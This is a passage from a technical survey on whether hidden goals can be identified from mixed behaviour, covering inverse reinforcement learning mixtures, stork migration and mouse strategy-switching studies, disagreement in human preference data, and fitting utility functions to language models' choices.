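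The guarantee may not be enough for inferring goals, because its exceptions include policies that agree in some states. Suppose an episode contains one choice in each of three states, and the two hidden policies differ in only two of them. The ranks are then 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5 instead of 6, and infinitely many mixtures again fit the observed behaviour. Such agreement would be very unlikely if all the probabilities were picked at random, but unsurprising if the two policies came from goals that largely overlap.

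Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies can't replace these conditions. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman that has three hidden classes and four observations with two possible outcomes each. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent frequencies. But the distributions the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many values of the unknowns fit the same data.

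### Choices in changing states

In a sequential problem, the agent's state changes from step to step and partly depends on its earlier choices. Economists often have records of many people over a few periods and suspect that these people belong to several hidden types. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) worked out what the changing state means for such data in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*.

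The paper's simplest case makes three assumptions. First, a person's choice depends on the current state but not separately on the previous choice. Second, any state can follow any combination of state and choice in one step. Third, the transition probabilities are the same for all types. The observer can then estimate the transition probabilities directly from the data and divide each record's probability by them. This leaves a weighted sum over the types of products of choice probabilities, as in the one-state example. The first period needs separate treatment because a person's starting state may depend on their type.

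Kasahara and Shimotsu start from a result by Hall and Zhou for two types and no variation in the state, which allows each type's choice probabilities to change from period to period. Two periods then give 3 equations for 5 unknowns, and three periods give 7 equations for 7 unknowns. Changes in the state add many more equations, because each sequence of states has its own. If the state has d possible values, T periods give on the order of dᵀ equations. Kasahara and Shimotsu conclude that three periods are enough for any number of types up to the number of states, provided that the types respond differently enough to changes in the state.

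A soft-optimal agent satisfies the assumption about earlier choices, since its policy depends only on the current state. The assumption about reaching every state is more restrictive. In a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time, it can't go from one state to most others in a single step.

Kasahara and Shimotsu also allow the previous choice to affect the current one, which raises the requirement to six periods. Some increase is expected because neighbouring choices are no longer independent within a type. Holding every second choice fixed makes the choices in between independent again, but leaves only about half of the periods usable. The result lets an observer separate a habit from a difference between types, which is often the reason for using these models. It is consistent with the earlier finding that one agent with memory can imitate any mixture, because the agent that imitates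 A and B must track all its earlier choices, whereas an agent in Kasahara and Shimotsu's model remembers only the last one.

### A mixture of rewards and temperatures

These results recover policies but not rewards. Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the two inferences in a single theorem. In their model, the hidden coin determines one of K rewards and one of H temperatures, and the agent follows the resulting soft-optimal policy for the whole trajectory. The set of temperatures is the same for every reward, so there are K × H components.

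To give each policy only one reward and one temperature, Zhu and colleagues restrict the rewards. In every state, the rewards of the different actions must average zero, and the reward function as a whole must have a root-mean-square size of 1. The observer must also know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the features that make up the reward, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other eventually. Every combination of a reward and a temperature must have a positive weight. Under these conditions, the distribution of trajectories with at least

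T = 2KH|S| − 1

steps determines the rewards, the temperatures and the weights, where |S| is the number of states. If the observer doesn't know K and H but knows that K × H is at most R, then 2R|S| − 1 steps are enough to determine those numbers as well.

The proof starts with infinitely long trajectories. Because each trajectory follows one policy throughout, the frequencies of its state-action pairs converge to values that depend on that policy. The observer can infer the policy from these frequencies, convert it into the one permitted reward and temperature, and estimate the policy's weight from the share of trajectories with the same frequencies.

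Zhu and colleagues get from infinite trajectories to finite ones by describing the mixture as a system with KH|S| possible configurations, each consisting of a component and a state. They show that two such systems give the same probabilities to sequences of every length if they do so for all sequences up to a certain length. That length is one less than the systems' combined number of configurations, or 2KH|S| − 1 if each has KH|S|.

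The Left/Right example has one state. The normalised reward is +1 for Left and −1 for Right under A, and the reverse under B. Both have a temperature of 1.44. With K = 2 and H = 1, the formula gives T = 3.

That is the number of choices needed to separate A and B from the mixture of 0.3 and 0.95, but the theorem doesn't cover this comparison. With only two actions, the 0.95 policy has A's normalised reward and a temperature of 0.68, while the 0.3 policy has B's normalised reward and a temperature of 2.36. The mixture therefore uses only two of the four possible combinations of reward and temperature, and the theorem excludes such mixtures. An observer who assumed one shared temperature could identify A and B from pairs alone, since the policies would have to be equally far from 0.5. But if 0.3 and 0.95 had produced the pairs, the same observer would wrongly recover 0.8 and 0.2.

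The restriction on rewards also excludes a policy that is indifferent in every state, because its centred reward is zero everywhere and cannot be rescaled to size 1.

### How well the method works

The formula gives a sufficient length, but it may be much longer than necessary. Zhu and colleagues ran simulations on an 8-by-10 grid with nine actions, two rewards that favour opposite corners, and temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. With 80 states and four components, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 80 − 1 = 639 steps.

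They fitted the model by expectation–maximisation, or EM. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards, temperatures and weights, and calculates how likely each trajectory is to have come from each component. It then adjusts the guess to fit the trajectories better, counting each one towards a component in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The table gives average results for 300 trajectories. An agreement of 1 means the method sorted new trajectories perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The reward error is on a scale where each true reward has size 1.

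| Steps per trajectory | Agreement with the true components | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The method recovered the rewards quite accurately from trajectories of 100 steps, far fewer than 639, but it still put many of them in the wrong group. Reward estimates improve with more trajectories as well as longer ones. At 100 steps, increasing the number of trajectories from 50 to 300 reduced the reward error from 0.12 to 0.05 but raised the agreement only from 0.53 to 0.56. An observer may therefore learn which goals are in the mixture without being able to tell which one produced a particular episode.

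Adding a third reward made the results less reliable. The average error was 0.07 with 100 steps but rose to 0.16 with 1,000 steps and 0.18 with 2,000. More data can't make an identifiable model less identifiable, so the EM algorithm probably sometimes converged to a poor solution. Zhu and colleagues warn that EM's solution can depend on its starting point, and they use many starting points to reduce this risk.

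A model can predict behaviour well and still recover the wrong rewards. Zhu and colleagues fitted a simpler model, a mixture of four rewards with a single temperature, to trajectories generated from two rewards and two temperatures. At 1,000 steps its reward error was 0.71, against 0.02 for the correct model, and its agreement with the true components was 0.50 instead of 0.97. But it predicted new trajectories almost as well, with an average log-loss per action only about 0.002 higher than the correct model's, which was about 2.17. They also prove that a model of this kind can never match the correct one exactly once trajectories are long enough.

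The observer also has to decide how many rewards and temperatures to fit. Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In five simulated settings, this method gave the correct numbers in 90 to 100 percent of runs.

### The storks

Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to the autumn movements of 79 GPS-tagged white storks. They used one location per bird per day from August to October, which gave 140 tracks, each covering one bird in one year. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 cells. The reward could depend on the bird's expected position the next day and on whether it stayed where it was.

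A model with four rewards and three temperatures scored best. Two of the rewards favour flying south-west, one of them with longer stops. The third favours staying in the north, and the fourth favours flying further south into Africa. The birds' ages, which the model didn't use, support the grouping. Birds with the more direct south-western reward were 0.17 years old on average, and those with the northern reward were 2.4. Each extra year of age was associated with a 10.8 percentage point increase in the probability of having the northern reward.

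The evidence for more than one reward and more than one temperature is strong. A model with one of each scored 711 points worse than the best model, and even the best models with a single reward or a single temperature scored almost 180 points worse. The evidence for exactly four rewards is weak, since a model with three rewards scored only 1.75 points worse.

The identifiability theorem gives little support for the stork model. With 12 components and 7,893 states, the formula requires 189,431 steps, but the tracks average 74. The theorem also requires all 12 combinations of reward and temperature to occur, and three were practically empty. The simulations suggest that the method can still work despite either problem. It did well with short trajectories, and also when Zhu and colleagues gave one of four combinations a weight of zero. But the stork model has many more states and components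 than any of the simulations.

The higher temperatures may also partly reflect a purposeful search for rising air, which the model would treat as randomness. Birds with higher temperatures flew less directly and tended to be further ahead along the route. Zhu and colleagues connect this to an earlier study of a stork flock, in which the birds in front circled irregularly as they looked for rising air and those behind followed more smoothly.

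### Sorting trajectories without fitting rewards

An observer can also sort the trajectories first and then study each group. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives an algorithm for this and proves how much data it needs. For each trajectory, the algorithm estimates how often each state follows each state-action pair. It then uses all the trajectories to find the few directions in which these estimates really vary, discards the rest as noise, and groups trajectories whose estimates are close in those directions. EM can then refine the groups.

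Kausik and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an 8 by 8 grid, one of which tended to push the agent towards bad cells. It assigned 96.6 percent of trajectories to the right version on average, compared with 73.2 percent for randomly initialised EM. The trajectory length required depends on how quickly the starting point stops affecting later states, not directly on the number of states. In this test, that took about 25 steps, and accuracy improved sharply once trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps.

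The hidden difference in this test was in the environment, and the agent followed the same policy in both versions. The guarantee likewise depends on differences in transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover A and B, which act in the same environment. The algorithm can also compare how often trajectories visit each state-action pair, which could separate A from B, but the guarantee doesn't cover that comparison. The observer can bring such cases under the guarantee by treating each state-action pair as a single state. The probability of moving from one pair to the next includes the policy's choice of action, so a difference between policies becomes a difference between transition probabilities. This increases the number of states, and the number of trajectories the guarantee requires grows in proportion.

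Kausik and colleagues are more cautious than Zhu and colleagues about finding the number of components. They cite a result showing that likelihood-based methods can give the wrong number even with infinite data, and suggest counting the directions of variation that stand out from the noise.

### From policies to rewards

Once the observer has separated the policies, each still fits a family of rewards that differ by shaping and scale. Kasahara and Shimotsu note that recovering the types reduces the ambiguity to what it would be without hidden types, but no further. Requiring rewards to average zero in each state and have size 1 picks one member of each family, but nothing in the data shows that the agent actually pursues that reward.

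The two-state example, in which Right leads from s1 to s2, shows the effect this choice can have. The logarithmic rewards from earlier sections favour Left by 1.39 in both states for A and Right by 1.39 in both for B. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, centring these rewards raises the margin in s1 to 2.30 for A and lowers it to 0.47 for B. Both versions produce the same behaviour in this environment, but they lead to different predictions if the observer swaps the actions' effects in s1.

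| Policy | Left in s1, original environment | After the swap, logarithmic reward | After the swap, centred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

According to the centred reward, B would go Left more often than Right after the swap. The observer would reach this conclusion even after separating the policies correctly.

Normalisation also affects the temperatures. A and B are mirror images and equally random in both states, and their logarithmic rewards have the same temperature. But centring the rewards and scaling them to size 1, with equal weight on all four state-action pairs, gives A a temperature of 1.05 and B a temperature of 1.93. The number of temperatures in a mixture therefore depends partly on the choice of normalisation, and so does the finding that storks with different goals share three levels of consistency. The number of rewards is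 more robust, because two policies whose rewards differ only in shaping and scale have the same normalised reward under any choice of weights.

A second environment can narrow down each reward once the observer has matched the policies across the two environments. Records that identify the individual would show which policies belong together. Without them, the observer can try every pairing and look for a common reward. For example, A in the original two-state environment can't be paired with B in the swapped one, because both actions in s2 end the episode and no reward can favour Left there in one environment and Right in the other. If only one set of pairings gives common rewards, the observer has recovered the match. If the two environments also differ enough, the observer has recovered the rewards up to a constant.

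### Comparisons and rankings

The same problem arises when people compare responses from a language model and the developer wants to recover several hidden sets of preferences instead of one pooled reward. If each person answers only one question, the data contain only the pooled frequency of each answer. Asking more people makes these frequencies more precise, but the developer still can't tell which preferences belong to the same set.

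Suppose there are three responses, x, y and z. Half of the people give them rewards of 1.39, 0 and −1.39, and the other half give them the same rewards in reverse order. At a temperature of 1, the first group prefers x to y with probability 0.8 and x to z with probability 0.94, and the second group's preferences are the opposite. Every pooled comparison is an even split, as it would be if everyone were indifferent among the three.

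Asking each person to pick the best of the three reveals the difference. Indifferent people would pick y a third of the time. In the mixture, y is everybody's middle choice, so people pick it only 19 percent of the time and pick x and z about 40 percent each. A full ranking is more informative. If people rank the responses by picking the best and then the better of the remaining two, 31 percent produce the order x, y, z and another 31 percent produce the reverse, compared with 17 percent each under indifference.

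*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) gives a general version of this argument. It shows that when each person gives only a limited number of answers, binary comparisons are not enough to identify hidden preferences, however many people take part, but rankings of three or more responses are.

This doesn't conflict with Vandermeulen and Scott's result, which applies when the number of types has a known limit. With two types, three independent answers from each person to the same binary question would determine how often each type gives each answer. The number of answers required grows with the possible number of types, and no fixed number is enough for all mixtures. People are also likely to remember their first answer, in which case repeating the question wouldn't produce independent answers.

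## Can several goals be told apart from noise, error or switching?

An observer who has recovered several hidden policies still has to decide whether they reflect different goals. Policies can also differ because one is noisier or makes systematic mistakes, and a single agent can switch strategies partway through an episode. The observer can rule out some of these explanations, but only by assuming something about how the agent turns its goal into choices.

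### One goal at two temperatures

Suppose two policies choose among three options, which both value at 1, 0.5 and 0. One policy has a temperature of 0.25 and the other 2, and each acts in half of the episodes.

| | Best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 |
| Pooled | 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.135 |

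An observer who fits one reward at a temperature of 1 finds a gap of 1.06 between the best and middle options and 0.50 between the middle and worst, although the true gaps are equal. Assuming a different temperature doesn't make them equal, because it multiplies both gaps by the same number. The estimates are distorted because 94 percent of the choices of the worst option come from the noisy policy, compared with only a third of the choices of the best option.

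The fitted reward still ranks the options correctly but gets the strength of the preferences wrong. An agent with the true values would be indifferent between the middle option and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Under the fitted rewards, the middle option is worth 0.50 more than the worst and the coin toss 0.78 more, so the observer would wrongly predict that the agent prefers the coin toss.

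Like the repetition test, the changed-menu test can give a positive result even when the hidden policies share a goal. Here, removing the worst option lowers the pooled ratio of best to middle choices from 2.90 to 2.59.

To tell whether the goals differ, the observer must recover the policies separately and compare their log-ratios. These are 2 and 2 for the consistent policy and 0.25 and 0.25 for the noisy one. Because they are in the same proportion, one reward at two temperatures explains both policies. This explanation fails for A and B, whose preferences are opposed. The comparison needs at least three options, because with only two, a single goal fits any pair of policies that favour the same option.

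Two policies that usually make opposite choices in a task with several steps may still have the same goal. Suppose an agent can end the episode for a reward of 1, or continue and then receive 0.5 whichever of two final actions it takes. With no discounting, a soft-optimal agent with temperature λ values continuing at 0.5 + λ log 2, because the extra choice brings an entropy bonus. At a temperature of 0.25 that value is 0.67 and the agent usually stops, while at a temperature of 2 it is 1.89 and the agent usually continues. An observer who fits rewards to this behaviour has to include the entropy bonus to avoid mistaking the difference for a conflict of goals.

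### Many pairings of a goal and a decision procedure

So far, every agent has chosen better options more often, allowing for the entropy bonus. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy if the planner turns the reward into that policy.

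Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. To prove it, they take a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't rule out any reward, because a planner of this kind can produce the agent's behaviour in all of them.

One might hope to solve it by choosing the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. They show that three strange pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

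- A reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces the observed policy.
- A reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
- The negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

None of the three strange pairs can be much longer than the shortest compatible pair, because a program can get the policy from that pair by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. A similar step turns any pair into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its negative.

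B may prefer Right and pursue it, or prefer Left and consistently act against that preference. Both explanations fit B's behaviour equally well. Under the second, A and B have the same goal and B is very bad at achieving it. More data about their choices would not settle which explanation is correct, so we could not use it to determine whether A and B have one goal or two.

The claim that simplicity favours the strange pairs is weaker, because it also requires the pair that people would consider reasonable to be more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair would have to specify the exact size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it requires a programming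 language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions.

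Looking at how an agent makes its decisions might help tell its possible goals apart. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she calls when a card-based estimate of her chance of winning is above a half, or when an estimate based on Bob's manner is below a half. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest.

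Another approach is to assume a particular kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite methods designed for people who put too much weight on immediate rewards or are sensitive to risk. They also cite an attempt to learn the planner from data in a separate step, which ran into serious practical difficulties. In experiments they cite, a more accurate model of behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward.

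The treatment-switching method from the previous discussion of beliefs generalises if the observer already knows the agent's utility. Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that respond almost optimally to a wide range of changes in their environment. In almost all the decision problems the theorem covers, these agents' behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter for utility.

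### How much a wrong assumption matters

Since no model of behaviour is perfect, Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes an observer can make and still infer an acceptable reward. Suppose the observer assumes one rule for turning rewards into policies and the agent follows another. A strict test requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while a weaker test requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

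They compare exact optimality, soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality. Like a soft-optimal agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), but its Q is the value of acting optimally afterwards, with no entropy bonus.

| Observer's assumption | Mistakes that pass the strict test | Mistakes that pass the weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
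| Boltzmann rationality | Wrong temperature | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions likeliest |
| Soft optimality | Wrong temperature | Includes a wrong temperature, but has no simple description |

The condition for Boltzmann rationality is weak. If the observer assumes that the best actions are the most likely, B can't prefer Left, and a reward of zero can't explain B's uneven choices. But the observer then has to treat any mistake the agent makes most of the time as something it wants. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent does most often always satisfies the assumption.

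The condition also covers a pool of Boltzmann-rational policies that share a goal but have different temperatures. Each policy makes better actions more likely, so the pooled policy does too, and the observer infers a reward whose optimal policies are correct. The strict test still fails because the pool has no single temperature. In the three-option example, the fitted reward wrongly ranked a coin toss between the best and worst options above always choosing the middle one.

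Mistakes about the discount factor can be much more serious. Many rewards fit the agent's policy, and they differ by shaping terms that cancel only at the discount factor the observer has assumed. If the assumed value is γ′ and the true one is γ, a shaping term splits into

γ′ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = { γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) } + (γ′ − γ) E[Φ(s′)].

The part in braces is harmless for the real agent, but the last part is not, and the data do not limit the size of Φ. With γ′ = 0.91, γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 in some state, the observer's reward would include an extra 10 for reaching that state. Skalse and Abate measure errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between a reward and its opposite. They prove that the worst-case error is at least 0.5 for any mistake in the discount factor, however small, if the agent's actions affect where it goes. The same is true of mistakes about the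 transition probabilities.

Small errors in the observed policy can also have large effects on the inferred reward. An agent that goes Left with probability 0.501 has the opposite preference from one that goes Left with probability 0.499, but they behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. They note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely for a real agent and suggest excluding. But a fitted reward close to zero is quite likely for a pool of conflicting policies. Raising A's share of the episodes from 49 to 51 percent moves the pooled frequency of Left from 0.494 to 0.506, which reverses the inferred preference.

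### Switching within an episode

In the mixtures so far, one policy acts for the whole episode. A hidden Markov model lets the policy change during the episode. At each step the agent is in one of several hidden modes, each with its own policy. The next mode depends only on the current one, and a table gives the probability of moving from each mode to each other mode.

If the agent never changes mode, the model is an ordinary mixture of policies. If every row of the table is the same, the agent draws a new mode at every step, and in the one-state Left/Right example it behaves identically to the pooled policy. Most switching agents fall between these extremes.

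An observer can tell these cases apart by comparing choices at different distances. Suppose A and B are two modes, the agent is equally likely to start in either, and it stays in its current mode with probability q at each step. The probability that two choices d steps apart are both Left is

0.25 + 0.09 (2q − 1)ᵈ.

With q = 1, the probability is 0.34 at any distance. With q = 0.95, the agent stays in a mode for 20 steps on average, and the probability falls from 0.331 for neighbouring choices to 0.281 for choices ten steps apart. With q = 0.5, it is 0.25 at any distance.

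Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, give each mode its own reward. The probability of switching can depend on the agent's state and that state's features, such as a barrier on the path. They use EM to estimate the rewards and switching probabilities together, then find the most likely way to divide each trajectory into segments with different rewards.

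In one simulation, an agent crossing a five-by-five grid either headed for its destination or turned back towards its starting point. At each barrier, it switched from going forward to turning back with probability 0.269. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that visited one particular barrier, and the method still predicted the switching probabilities there accurately, because it had learned from the other barriers how barriers affect switching.

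They also studied the routes of 59 taxis in Singapore with the same starting point and destination. They inferred one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for taking a detour along particular roads. Drivers in the detour mode tended to stay in it while traffic was slow and to leave it when they could drive faster. The switching model fitted the routes better than a model with one reward per route. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the switching model, because the simpler model is a special case of it and the score included the routes used for fitting.

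Nguyen and colleagues argue that their model doesn't reduce to one with a single reward, because the agent may not see what triggers a switch until it reaches that point, and so can't plan for it. This rules out a single reward in an ordinary decision model, but a reward defined over whole histories could still reproduce the choices, as it can for any agent with memory.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, later relaxed the assumption that the next mode depends only on the current one. They use a small recurrent neural network to estimate the agent's current intention from everything observed so far. Their model predicted held-out data better than the alternatives in every setting they tried, which they take to suggest that both animals and artificial agents switch between distinct goals. This result is good evidence that the past matters,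 but weaker evidence that the agent has separate goals.

### Mice that alternate between strategies

Experiments on animal perception are a good test of whether errors come from switching between strategies or from noise, because researchers had long modelled these errors as noise. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, reanalysed the choices of 37 trained mice. On each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, with a contrast between 0 and 100 percent. The mouse turned a wheel to show which side the pattern was on. It received water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and an extra second's wait for a wrong one.

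Rodents make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. These mistakes, called lapses, can account for 10 to 20 percent of trials. The classic model treats them as random:

P(right) = ε_R + (1 − ε_L − ε_R) / (1 + exp(−w · x)).

Here x describes the stimulus and any other influences on the choice, w gives their weights, and ε_L and ε_R are the probabilities of going left or right regardless of x. The model is equivalent to tossing a biased coin on each trial to decide whether to pay attention, so one lapse doesn't make another more likely on the next.

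Ashwood and colleagues replaced the coin with a hidden Markov model. In each mode, the mouse's choice could depend on the stimulus, a constant bias, its previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. They included only mice with at least 3,000 trials in all, and from each session they kept just the opening 90 trials, during which the pattern had a 50 percent chance of being on the left.

A model with three modes predicted held-out choices better than the classic lapse model for all 37 mice. A simpler model, with one strategy and no lapses, was right 78 percent of the time. On average, the three-mode model's accuracy was 4.2 percent higher than the simpler model's and 2.8 percent higher than the lapse model's. These gains are modest for a single choice but add up over many trials. For one mouse, the 900 held-out trials were about 2.4 × 10²⁴ times as likely under the three-mode model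 as under the lapse model.

The three modes of this mouse had quite different levels of accuracy:

| Mode | Share of trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged, guided mainly by the stimulus | 69% | 90% |
| Biased to the left | 15% | 60% |
| Biased to the right | 16% | 58% |

The probability of staying in the same mode from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so a mode typically lasted tens of trials. The mouse changed mode at least once in about 71 percent of sessions, so it was not simply using different strategies on different days. Most of its lapses came in long runs while it was in a biased mode.

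Ashwood and colleagues show that, when trials are pooled, a model with three long-lasting modes can produce the same curve of choices against stimulus strength as the classic lapse model. Only the order of the trials distinguishes the two models.

The evidence for exactly three modes is less clear. Four or five modes predicted slightly better, but Ashwood and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret. Adding a fourth mostly split the engaged mode into two with slightly different biases. Random lapses may also occur alongside switching. Le et al. (2023) found both a high lapse rate and several modes of behaviour in mice doing a different task, in which the rewarded side changed from time to time.

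None of this shows that the mice had several goals. A mouse in a biased mode may want water as much as ever but be paying less attention. Its bias, which looks like error in balanced trials, could also be a sensible response to what usually comes later. After the first 90 trials of each session, the pattern appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, and the favoured side changed every 20 to 100 trials. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* analysed mice in a changing environment of this kind and found two engaged and two biased modes. The mice performed well, and tended to use the left-biased mode when the left side was more likely and the right-biased mode when the right side was.

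Changing the rewards can help to separate error from purpose. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) altered the size or probability of the reward rats received for one action, and only the lapses towards that action changed. Inattention and clumsy movements would not explain this, but we would expect it if the rats were deliberately trying uncertain actions to learn their value. On this account, some of the choices that a standard model would treat as noise serve the same goal as the correct ones.

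### What disagreement between people means

When developers ask people to compare a language model's responses, people can also disagree for several reasons. They may have opposed preferences, each person may answer inconsistently, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines which of these causes can be told apart using different kinds of data.

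For any pair of responses, they give each person a probability a of having no preference. They also define m as the probability that the person prefers the first response minus the probability that the person prefers the second. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m, is the overall preference.
- τ, the variance of m between people, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a, is the share of answers that express no preference.

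If people with no preference are forced to choose and toss a fair coin to do so, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Forced answers from anonymous people therefore determine μ but not α or τ. Any combination of α and τ that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² is consistent with the data.

Suppose the first response wins 70 percent of the time, so μ = 0.4. It could be that 70 percent of people firmly prefer it and 30 percent firmly prefer the other response, which makes τ = 0.84 and α = 0. It could also be that 40 percent firmly prefer it and the remaining 60 percent have no preference. A developer might want to offer different responses to different people in the first case, but would have little reason to in the second.

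An even split can come from still more varied populations. In one example from the table, half of the people answer like A and half like B, with the first response in place of Left.

| Population | First response wins | Same person changes answer when asked again | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal groups with firm, opposed preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
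| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half like A and half like B | 50% | 32% | 0% |

If people can abstain, the developer can measure α directly and still estimate μ from the remaining answers. This separates people with no preference from those with one, but telling firmly opposed groups from people who answer inconsistently requires asking the same people again, because nobody abstains in either case. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer by exactly τ/2. In the mixture of A and B, these rates are 50 and 32 percent, so τ is 0.36. Repeated answers can't be used to find α, because someone with no preference who is forced to toss a coin looks the same as someone whose preference varies at random. The developer can determine all three quantities only from data with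 both repeated answers and an option to abstain.

Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the right response to disagreement was, depending on the case, to average out noise, personalise, or ask for more information. A rule based only on forced answers did little better than guessing. Repeated answers showed which cases called for personalisation, and abstentions showed which called for more information. Choosing reliably among all three responses required both kinds of data.

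The simulations follow the model's assumptions, including that a person's repeated answers are independent and that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either response. If these people tend to pick whichever response comes first, forced answers no longer determine even μ. An abstention could mean that the person finds the responses equally good, can't compare them, or refuses to answer. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that persistent disagreement need not reflect different values, because people may consistently interpret the task differently.

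## Do a language model's choices fit one utility function across contexts?

One utility function fits a large language model's choices fairly well when the question always takes the same form. When the same choice arises in different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, the broad ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the finer ranking and the trade-offs change by more than random variation would explain. These changes could reflect one objective that takes the context into account or a separate set of preferences for each context, and the evidence so far doesn't show which.

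### How researchers fit the utilities

The usual data are forced choices. A researcher describes two outcomes, such as receiving $10,000 and saving 100 dogs from death, and asks the language model which it prefers. The researcher repeats the question to estimate the probability of each answer.

To turn these probabilities into utilities, researchers often use a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist who proposed it in 1927. It gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a noise scale σ(x). Each time the outcome comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and the agent picks the outcome with the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, so

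P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a noise scale of 1, the agent picks x 76 percent of the time. Raising x's noise scale to 2 lowers this to 67 percent. The idea is the same as in the economists' account of soft optimality, but the shocks follow a bell curve and each outcome can have its own amount of noise.

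These separate noise scales can make the effect of context look like noise. Suppose x has a mean of 1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, with a noise scale of 0.5 in both. Its pooled mean is then 0 and its pooled variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The pooled choices favour x 25 percent of the time against an outcome with a constant mean of 1 and a noise scale of 0.5. A Thurstone model with the pooled mean and variance predicts 21 percent, which is close. An observer would conclude that the agent is unsure about x, although it has a clear opinion in every context.

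### Coherent choices under one prompt

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. Comparing all 124,750 pairs would have taken too many queries, so they concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities or pairs they had rarely sampled.

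Larger models made more coherent choices. They were more decisive, and their answers varied less when the same comparison came in a different form. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1 percent. Utilities fitted to larger models' choices also better predicted their preferences in pairs left out of the fit.

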